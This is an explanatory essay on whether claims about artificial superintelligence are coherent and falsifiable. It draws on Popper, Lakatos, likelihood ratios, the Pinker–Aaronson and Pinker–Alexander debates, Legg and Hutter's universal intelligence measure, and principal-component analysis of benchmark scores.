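# Falsifiability and specificity of claims about artificial superintelligence

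## Kinds of claims about superintelligence and what it takes to test them

An artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine whose intellectual abilities would far exceed those of people. Many researchers, company executives and philosophers expect one, but they disagree about when it will come and whether anyone should want it. Here, an advocate is anyone who thinks superintelligence is a meaningful and realistic prospect, including those who dread it, and a sceptic is anyone who thinks the idea is incoherent, untestable or unsupported by evidence.

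*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The usual definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

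That wording leaves open how the machine works and how much counts as "greatly", and it isn't entirely clear about which humans the machine has to beat. An earlier definition by Bostrom, quoted in the draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, compares the machine with "the best human brains" in practically every field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used a third version in its survey of experts, a machine that greatly surpasses "every human in most professions". A system that outperformed ordinary people in almost every field, but not the leading specialists, might meet the 2014 definition on one reading and would fail the other two.

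### Narrow systems, general systems and language models

A narrow AI system is one that its makers built for one kind of task. Chess programs are the usual example, and search engines and the software in self-driving cars are others. Each may do its own job better than a person but be unable to do other kinds of tasks. For example, Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest holding a chessboard up to the camera of a self-driving car, which cannot offer a legal move.

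General-purpose capability is one system's ability to do many kinds of tasks well, including ones its developers did not build it for. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a good deal of it. Developers train such a model on a very large amount of text by having it predict the next word or piece of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can then translate a letter, find a bug in computer code or explain a tax form, though nobody wrote a separate program for any of these tasks.

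Generality comes in degrees, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can capture it, because there are so many possible goals and settings and no neutral way to weight them. Whether or not they are right, the distinction between narrow and general systems matters for testing. Bostrom's definition is about breadth, so the kind of system that achieves a result matters as much as the result. A program built to predict protein shapes may do so better than any biologist, which is excellent evidence that narrow systems can be useful but rather weak evidence that some machine will soon surpass people at law or diplomacy.

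### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about superintelligence usually contain four separate claims. The possibility claim is that a superintelligence could exist or, more boldly, will exist some day. The arrival claim gives a date. The benefit claim is that a superintelligence would solve certain problems that people have failed to solve. The danger claim is that it would do great harm, perhaps to the point of human extinction.

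Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 is now dated, but it shows that people can roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree on how likely superintelligence is to follow. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 replies. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was, once such a machine existed, that superintelligence would follow within two years and within thirty, and separately how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. People who had attended two conferences on general AI gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and a sample of the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. For the step to superintelligence within thirty years, the conference group's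 median probability was 90% and the most cited researchers' was 50%.

The two groups also differed on the consequences. On average, the conference group gave a 28% chance of an "extremely good" outcome and a 24% chance of an existential catastrophe, while the most cited researchers gave 20% and 8%. The group that expected more benefit also expected more danger, so a high estimate for one is not an argument against the other. Bostrom (2026) makes both claims in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and argues that from the standpoint of people now alive, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

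The claim that superintelligence is possible is also separate from the claim that it would be beneficial. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* grants that a machine with superlative abilities of every kind is logically possible, but argues that it might need so much time and computing power that its answers would come too late to help with a problem like climate change.

Even careful writers conflate these claims. Müller and Bostrom report the answers about good and bad outcomes under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question asked respondents to assume only high-level machine intelligence. A respondent who expected capable machines to do harm but thought superintelligence would never come would still have added to the total for bad outcomes.

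Claims about benefit and danger are also conditional. "If a superintelligence exists, it will cure ageing" would be false only if a superintelligence existed and ageing went uncured, so nobody can observe a counterexample until there is one. Evidence from today's systems can bear on the claim, but only given some assumption about how closely a much more capable system would resemble them.

### Falsifiability

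The test that sceptics most often apply comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994), who argued that scientific theories differ from others in being falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against them. His favourite example was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a different amount than Newtonian theory did. Arthur Eddington measured the bending during the solar eclipse of 1919, and any result would have counted against at least one of the two theories. Popper contrasted relativity with psychoanalysis, using the example of one man who drowns a child and another who risks his life to save one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, an analyst can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, so nothing that either man did could have counted against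 the theory.

Critics can be too quick to call a claim unfalsifiable. They first have to look at what its defenders have committed themselves to. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied that Popper had not read Freud closely enough, and pointed to an 1895 passage in which Freud said that phobias in people with normal sexual lives would refute his theory of anxiety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Grünbaum thought Freud's theory was falsifiable but did badly.

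Popper's criterion rests on a logical difference between universal and existential statements. A universal statement, such as "all swans are white", covers an unlimited number of cases, so no number of white swans can prove it, but one black swan refutes it. The reverse is true of an existential statement, such as "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove it, but no number of failed searches can disprove it, because there could be a unicorn somewhere no one has looked.

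"A superintelligence will exist some day" is a statement of the second kind, with years in place of fields. Building one would prove it true, but if nobody has built one by 2050, or even by 2500, an advocate can still say it will happen later. Building one would refute the claim that no superintelligence will ever exist, but no amount of waiting could prove that claim. By Popper's criterion, only the denial is therefore scientific, though this doesn't make it more probable.

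A well-tested law can rule out what observation alone cannot. Physicists can reject perpetual motion machines without searching everywhere for one, because such a machine would violate the conservation of energy. Nobody has found a law with comparable support that limits machine intelligence, so the claim that superintelligence is possible remains open.

Popper thought unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and useful. They could suggest ideas, and they could become testable later, as Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did once astronomers had worked out what to look for. Objecting that nobody can refute a claim about superintelligence is therefore different from objecting that the word "superintelligence" is meaningless, and an advocate may have a good answer to only one of these objections.

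### Adding a date, a task and a pass mark

Adding a date fixes part of the problem. "A superintelligence will exist by the end of 2035" is false if none exists on 1 January 2036. But people might not agree on whether one exists. The 2012–13 survey defined high-level machine intelligence in terms of "most human professions" and a "typical human", and one expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could do the work of clerks, drivers and shop assistants would cover a great many workers but only a small part of any list of occupations. If that machine existed on the agreed date, two respondents could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

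A testable claim about superintelligence needs a task and a pass mark. A hypothetical example is "By the end of 2035 a general-purpose AI system, working from published research, will design a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and two independent laboratories will make the material and confirm this." The room-temperature superconductor is a named problem, meaning a particular problem stated in advance whose solution would count as evidence. Confirmation by the two laboratories is the pass mark. The claim also specifies the kind of system, so a program built only for materials research would not count. If no system had met these conditions by the end of 2035, the claim would be false.

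Every added detail makes a claim more likely to fail, which Popper considered a merit. The statement that all planets move in circles is more informative and easier to refute than the statement that they move in ellipses, because every circle is an ellipse but most ellipses are not circles. Similarly, a forecast about machines is easier to refute if it specifies exactly what a system will do, what kind of system will do it and by when.

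However, the specific claim can be false even if the grand one is true, because a missed deadline in 2035 doesn't rule out success by 2045. It can also be true without proving the grand claim. A system that had designed the superconductor would have solved one problem, whereas Bostrom's definition requires great superiority in virtually all domains.

How an advocate responds to a missed deadline also matters. Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory by adding an assumption, provided that the addition led to new predictions that could fail. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling at it, worked out where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Lakatos (1973) pointed out that scientists hardly ever drop a theory merely because some facts contradict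 it. He therefore proposed judging a whole research programme, meaning a core of ideas together with the changing assumptions around it. A progressive programme predicts new facts, some of which turn out to be true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to forecast a comet's return seventy-two years ahead. A degenerating programme only explains facts after they are known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that a prediction counts as new only if it does not also follow from rival programmes or conventional wisdom. A forecast that next year's AI models will be somewhat better than this year's therefore lends very little support to an advocate's position if most sceptics would predict the same.

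### Likelihood ratios

Most forecasts about AI are probabilities, and strict falsification does not fit them well. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a superintelligence by 2040 has not been refuted if 2041 arrives without one. For such claims there is a weaker standard that is also easier to use. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one claim is true than if its rival is. To apply it, multiply the odds before the observation by the ratio:

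odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an advocate believes that AI is on course for superintelligence within twenty years, and a sceptic believes that progress has nearly run out. They pick a difficult test. The advocate thinks there is an 80% chance that some system will pass it by the end of next year, and the sceptic thinks there is a 40% chance. An onlooker considers the two views equally likely, so the starting odds are one to one. If a system passes, the onlooker multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two chances, 80 to 40, and they become two to one for the advocate, a probability of about 67%. If no system passes, the onlooker uses the chances of failure, 20% and 60%, and the odds become three to one for the sceptic. If both views had given an 80% chance of a pass, the ratio would have been one, and even an impressive result would have left the onlooker's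 odds unchanged.

In the survey, for example, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, and so a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then. Anyone who had ruled out its arrival gave a 100% chance to the same outcome. It did not arrive, and the ratio between the two probabilities is only nine to ten. Both sides could fairly say they had expected this, and an onlooker had almost no reason to move towards either view.

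Popper would have objected to this method because, as Lakatos recalled in the same talk, he argued that every theory has a mathematical probability of zero whatever the evidence. But his argument was about universal laws, which cover infinitely many cases, and the arrival of a certain kind of machine by a certain year is one event. A more practical worry is that the figures are judgements. People who already know a result easily believe they expected it, which is a good reason to write the numbers down before the test. Multiplying the ratios from several tests also requires the results to be independent. Three independent results at two to one would raise even odds to eight to one, but three tests of much the same skill may amount to little more than one result.

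The standard still requires both sides to assign probabilities before the test. An advocate who would have explained a pass and a failure equally well has assigned no probability to either, so no ratio can be calculated. The same is true of a sceptic who dismisses every success after it happens. Claims of benefit and danger can't be tested directly until a superintelligence exists, so testing them sooner depends largely on whether the two sides can find an earlier observation to which they would assign different probabilities. The charge that arguments for AI extinction cannot be falsified is hardest to answer where nobody has named such an observation.

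## Pinker and Aaronson on whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

The most basic objection to claims about superintelligence is that the idea makes no sense, which would leave nothing to test. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made this objection in the summer of 2022 in a debate with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to take a year away from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI. They were arguing about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that wrote fluent text but also made silly mistakes. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), published on 27 June, contains an essay by Pinker, a response, and Pinker's reply. A second round followed on 21 July.

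### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker doubted that the human mind works the way GPT-3 does, partly because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text and a child talks fairly well after three years. He treated whether bigger models of the same kind would lead to artificial general intelligence as a separate question. He thought that question was probably ill-conceived, because most descriptions of general intelligence are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. The mystical descriptions credit a machine with the power to solve any problem. He added that no logician had outlined a normative model of general intelligence, meaning an account of what an ideally intelligent agent would do. Even Alan Turing, he wrote, had replaced the question with whether a machine could fool an observer.

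Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". The goal matters because a basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. The environment matters too, because a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce only "better and better gadgets", since nobody needs the best self-driving car to be a good babysitter too.

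The definition is respectable. *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), a round-up of reactions to the debate, quotes a reader who recognised it as almost word for word that of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. But Pinker's conclusion does not follow from it. Andrew Gauthier, commenting on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the same basketball player can work out tactics for both sets of rules. Pinker had counted the tactics rather than the systems that come up with them. One system might do well at many goals in many environments, and people can only find out how many by building and testing systems.

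### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that could say whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, the AI would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein published the theories in 1905 and 1915, one and eleven years after 1904, and a thousandth of those periods is about nine hours and four days. After a year, the AI would have had the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

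One way to build such an AI would be to simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to do this, and used it only to show that the machine is possible in principle. The argument depends on the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, which he assumed Pinker accepted. Aaronson wrote in the comments that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to believe, like the physicist Roger Penrose, that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce. He then added sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker, all able to talk to thousands of copies of themselves. If they would soon become the main intellectual force on Earth, they count as a superintelligence, and whether anyone can build them is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

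Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas. His record in quantum physics was mixed, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. To secure peace, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. A machine that gave such advice in seconds would hardly count as superintelligent. Pinker is right about a lone Einstein, who would fall well short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". The objection is weaker against the whole crowd, which could include people with good political judgement.

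Pinker also argued that speed is of little help in a search that grows exponentially. There are 2^n possible theories of n bits. A thousand is roughly 2^10, so someone who checks theories one by one, a thousand times faster, can cover theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. Ten bits is little more than one typed character. Scientists succeed because they look in the tiny part of the space where the true theory is likely to be, and Pinker said this takes quality of intelligence, not just speed.

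In the first comment under the post, Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". He had started with an AI already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and then sped it up. He could have imagined an AI with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible. Aaronson is right on this point, because Pinker's arithmetic applies to blind search and Einstein did not search blindly.

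However, Einstein's shortcuts might not have led to many more discoveries. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, imagined a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, but whose IQ might be no lower than Einstein's. Sped up a thousand times, he would probably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis wrote that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity in a week, but that nobody could be confident about how much more would follow. Aaronson accepted that another thousand years of Einstein's work might add little, but he thought this a radical position and not a reasonable default. There isn't much evidence either way, because the sped-up Einstein would need less than three weeks to do everything the real one did between 1904 and his death in 1955.

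Pinker also objected that experiments limit the pace of science. Faster thinking would not shorten particle accelerator runs or clinical trials, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already acknowledged that his simulated Einstein would have an excruciating wait for experimental results. A commenter, Mateus Araújo, replied that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have developed it 43 years early. That may be true of relativity, but a similar claim about a new drug is harder to believe. Pinker is right that thought alone would not speed up most sciences a thousandfold, but this limits what a superintelligence could do without making the idea incoherent.

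### Superpowers and the general-purpose computer

The second round began when the writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g* should not extend beyond the human range. Pinker had defended *g*, the general factor that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across mental tests. In his answer, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker said that *g* describes differences among people and explains almost nothing about how minds work, just as a magazine's overall rating of a car explains nothing about how engines work.

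He then compared superintelligence to the powers of Superman. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, enormous strength, X-ray vision and so on, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. That doesn't mean a single advanced physiology produces all these powers, or that anabolic steroids, which make athletes faster and stronger, could create it in large enough doses. Engineers build machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each relies on its own technology, and the concept of "superpower" would be useless for understanding them.

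By July Pinker had changed his position. In June he had called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, but now he said that he was not quibbling about the meaning of a word. People could define "superintelligence", as they can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and might even recognise it, but this did not make it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson answered that these examples are not alike. A square circle is a contradiction, but people could recognise a perpetual motion machine if they saw one, and only the laws of physics rule it out. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, the idea makes sense and the argument is about whether such a thing can exist.

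Aaronson therefore wins the argument about coherence. Pinker's new position also needs a new kind of support, such as a physical law, and he named none. Aaronson argued that the human brain is unlikely to be near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal restricts its size, its energy supply is small, and natural selection never favoured skill at algebraic number theory.

Pinker answered that recognising a thing on sight is a poor test in science, and that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world, only to "our own unconstrained imagination". Aaronson replied that digital computers, too, once existed only in the imagination. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a future device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different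 abilities into one machine, as if the same "superpower" could provide them all.

This is a good answer to the Superman analogy, because the computer's many uses have a common cause. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation that any other such machine could, given the right program. But no similar theorem shows that one machine could outdo people at everything. Programmers also had to write separate software for music, calendars and maps, which sounds somewhat like Pinker's gadgets. The example shows that a strange bundle of abilities can turn out to be real, but not that superintelligence will.

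Pinker offered the counterexample of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people predicted in the 1960s. They break no law of physics but would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. He wrote in 2022 that engineers had struggled to automate driving for longer than he had expected, although the goal is simple and the rewards are huge, and that "everything" includes a great many tasks like it. He also asked who would pay to duplicate an entire human being. Aaronson thought that much of this was a question of timescale. The nineteenth-century sceptic would have been right to warn engineers that each use of the computer would take decades of work, but this would not have shown that the device made no sense.

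A commenter named Ted tried to clarify Pinker's position with a list of claims, from strongest to weakest. The first was that no logically possible exchange of text with a machine would amount to superintelligence. The second was that no computer could produce such an exchange, the third that none could do so with the physical resources available on Earth, and the fourth that none could with current training methods and chips. Ted thought Pinker had retreated from the first claim to the third. Aaronson likewise concluded that Pinker was now predicting, as an empirical matter, that nothing Pinker would recognise as superintelligence will ever exist. Pinker wrote only that we "almost certainly" will never meet a Superman. Without the "almost", this claim is falsifiable, since one superintelligent machine would refute it.

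### A formula for general intelligence

Pinker's remark that nobody had produced a normative model of general intelligence was wrong. Fifteen years earlier Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed one that applies to people, animals and machines alike. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He and Marcus Hutter began with an informal definition that is close to Pinker's, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

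Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sign Σ means "add up", and the sum has one term for each environment μ in a set E. The agent, π, can be any rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment is a rule that sets the chances of what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ over the whole future. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward can never exceed 1. The sum, Υ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

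The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), determines how much each environment counts. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a twenty-bit program. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

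The formula, like Pinker's argument, starts with performance at separate tasks. Basketball under professional rules and basketball under college rules would be two environments, and trying to lose would be a third, because the rewards would differ. But the formula then adds up the terms, which puts all these performances on a single scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment in E, calculates how likely each is given what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

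Readers of the blog also raised a mathematical objection based on the No Free Lunch theorems. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* explains that these theorems show every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible tasks. Some people take this as proof that general intelligence is impossible, but the theorems give equal weight to every possible task, including prediction in worlds with no pattern. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by weighting environments unequally. Aaronson pointed out that equal weighting is a strong and false assumption, because the real world has many patterns that both brains and language models exploit.

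Legg and Hutter did not, however, explain how intelligence works, which is what Pinker most wanted. They were interested only in performance, and said that an agent with a high score would be highly intelligent even if it worked by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. Knowing their formula would not enable an engineer to build an intelligent agent.

### The limits of the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To be sure that no shorter program describes an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent in randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) attempted an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.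 A definition can be good even if it is uncomputable. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, and although they can't check for every possible regularity, they can check for a great many.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. That is usually harmless, but here K is in an exponent, so a difference of twenty bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

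Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an environment gives no reward ever again if an agent starts with the action AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. On some reference machines this environment has 99% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". They considered such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

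This partly restores Pinker's case. The score depends on which environments are included and how they are weighted, as he would have expected, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that there is no neutral way to weight goals applies here too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring performance across a wide range of environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to set the weights.

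Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, someone can invent an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. If "every way" includes environments like these, the phrase "smarter than humans in every way" describes something impossible, and Pinker was right to call it mystical. Bostrom's more modest definition covers only "domains of interest". Suppose people agreed on a list of a thousand tasks that matter to them, and one system beat the best human at each. It would have a higher total score however anyone weighted the tasks, so people could call it superintelligent without first agreeing on a single measure of intelligence.

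In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly disagreed over the same distinction. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun said there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and argued that human intelligence only appears general. Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, Hassabis thinks that such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

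Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, writes that there is still no widely accepted definition that covers both people and machines. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought such a definition should be judged by whether it is close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple, and that it made little sense to ask whether it is correct. Legg and Hutter's measure is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. It is further from ordinary usage, because Legg and Hutter could not say how well a human would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do about as well. Without a human score, the measure is not much use for deciding when a machine has surpassed people.

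### How much thinking alone can do

In the comments on the first round, Aaronson came to think the real disagreement was about whether pure intellectual ability can change the world. Suppose AI systems only ever pursue narrow goals, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or making a hit romantic comedy. Suppose also that they outdo the best people at any such goal when given enough training data. Pinker could still say that there are only gadgets, but a gadget could do any important intellectual work better than people could.

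Davis doubted that thinking faster would be enough even to write great novels. He argued that they come out of a lifetime of experience, so a sped-up Jane Austen might write *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes but never write *Emma*. Aaronson replied by proposing something close to a proper test. Literary scholars would grow up with a library that has everything except Austen, then read her novels and the machine's without knowing which are which. If they thought the machine's novels were equally good, Davis would have to explain why the machine had not needed a lifetime of experience.

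Aaronson also thought it obvious that the future would belong more to AI than to people once AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new fusion reactors from a vague description and write masterpieces by the thousand. He admitted he had no conclusive argument for this. Neither he nor Pinker put a probability on any of these feats in their 2022 posts. Pinker also did not say what a gadget for mathematics could not do, so it is hard to say how strongly an AI proof of the hypothesis would support either view.

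In the second round, Aaronson turned to the record of existing language models. They had learned basic arithmetic, then word problems with several steps, and researchers were working on competition mathematics. He asked why progress would follow the order of a human education unless the models were gaining something like general mathematical ability. Davis answered that it had not followed that order. GPT-3 did worse on problems with small numbers and two operations, such as (1 + 7) × 3, than on single operations with four-digit numbers. Another program could solve extremely complicated calculus problems, but only if the variable was *x* and the numbers were small. Test scores can settle a disagreement like this one if someone collects them for enough models and kinds of task.

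## Whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate skills

Pinker took up the argument again in 2026, this time with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September Alexander challenged him on social media to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and gave his arguments in writing. Alexander replied with his own open letter, and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). They disagreed first about whether an AI system has a general ability that can grow or only a collection of skills.

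### Pinker's mechanism and Alexander's trend

Pinker complained that forecasts of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thought of any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and added that it can know only as much about the world as observation and experiment can teach it. For example, a pocket calculator made a million times faster still couldn't check spelling. Robbins (2026) raised the same objection with the question "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the novelist's voice.

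Alexander replied that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually pass people. The last step does not follow from steady improvement alone, because a series that runs 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each time covering half the remaining distance to 100, keeps rising but never passes 100. Alexander accepted that progress will level off somewhere, but saw no compelling reason for it to do so "just before the AI reaches human level". He is right that anyone who names a ceiling has to defend it. However, if Pinker is right about mechanisms, each skill could have its own ceiling, with some far above human level and others below it.

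Alexander also reviewed Pinker's earlier doubts, which began in 2019 with GPT-2. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Aaronson also remembered Pinker as one of the people who were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could do the addition in the trophy question, and by the autumn of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved a famous problem about fluid flow.

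According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026) ("Harvard psychologist"), a Chinese news report on his letter, Pinker has conceded part of this by admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become. The record counts against him as a forecaster, though less than Alexander suggests, because doubting that progress will be exponential is not the same as predicting that it will stop. It counts less against his theory, because a mechanism can be good at many more problems than its critics expected and still be bad at others.

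A right answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. A model might answer the trophy question correctly because Marcus's examples were in its training text, which is called contamination. It might have learned a method that works only for short sums about objects on tables, or a general way of handling quantities that also helps it with bank statements and chemistry. Researchers can test for these possibilities by changing the question, for example by using larger numbers, adding irrelevant details or having someone remove a trophy. A memorised answer fails once the numbers change, a narrow method fails after somewhat larger changes, and only the general method still works when the question is about a different subject.

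### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have one general ability or many separate skills. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Alexander pointed out that Pinker has defended *g* in people, and asked why machines should not have something similar. Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test scores that best separates the test-takers.

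Suppose a hundred AI models take five tests. A researcher first rescales the scores on each test to have an average of zero and a variance (a measure of spread) of one, so the total variance is five. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise bigger weights alone could increase the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. Together, the five components account for all the variance.

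Now suppose that every pair of tests correlates at 0.75. All the tests are on the same footing, so each gets the same weight, 1/√5. The variance of a plain sum of the five scores is the five variances plus twice the ten correlations, or 5 + 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 20. The weights reduce this by a factor of five, to 4. Dividing by the total variance of five gives the first component's share:

(1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5 = 80%

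The first component explains 80% of the variance, and each of the other four explains 5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each of the five would explain 20%, so the 80% should be compared with 20%, not zero. Even with a first component this large, a model's results can be quite uneven across tests. Two models with the same score on the first component would still commonly differ by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on any one test, roughly the gap between an average pupil and one who beats 73% of the class.

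Alexander's main evidence that AI has a general factor is that a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in language models' benchmark scores. The figure comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which used the scores of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. This first component was roughly a weighted average of all eight scores. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variance.

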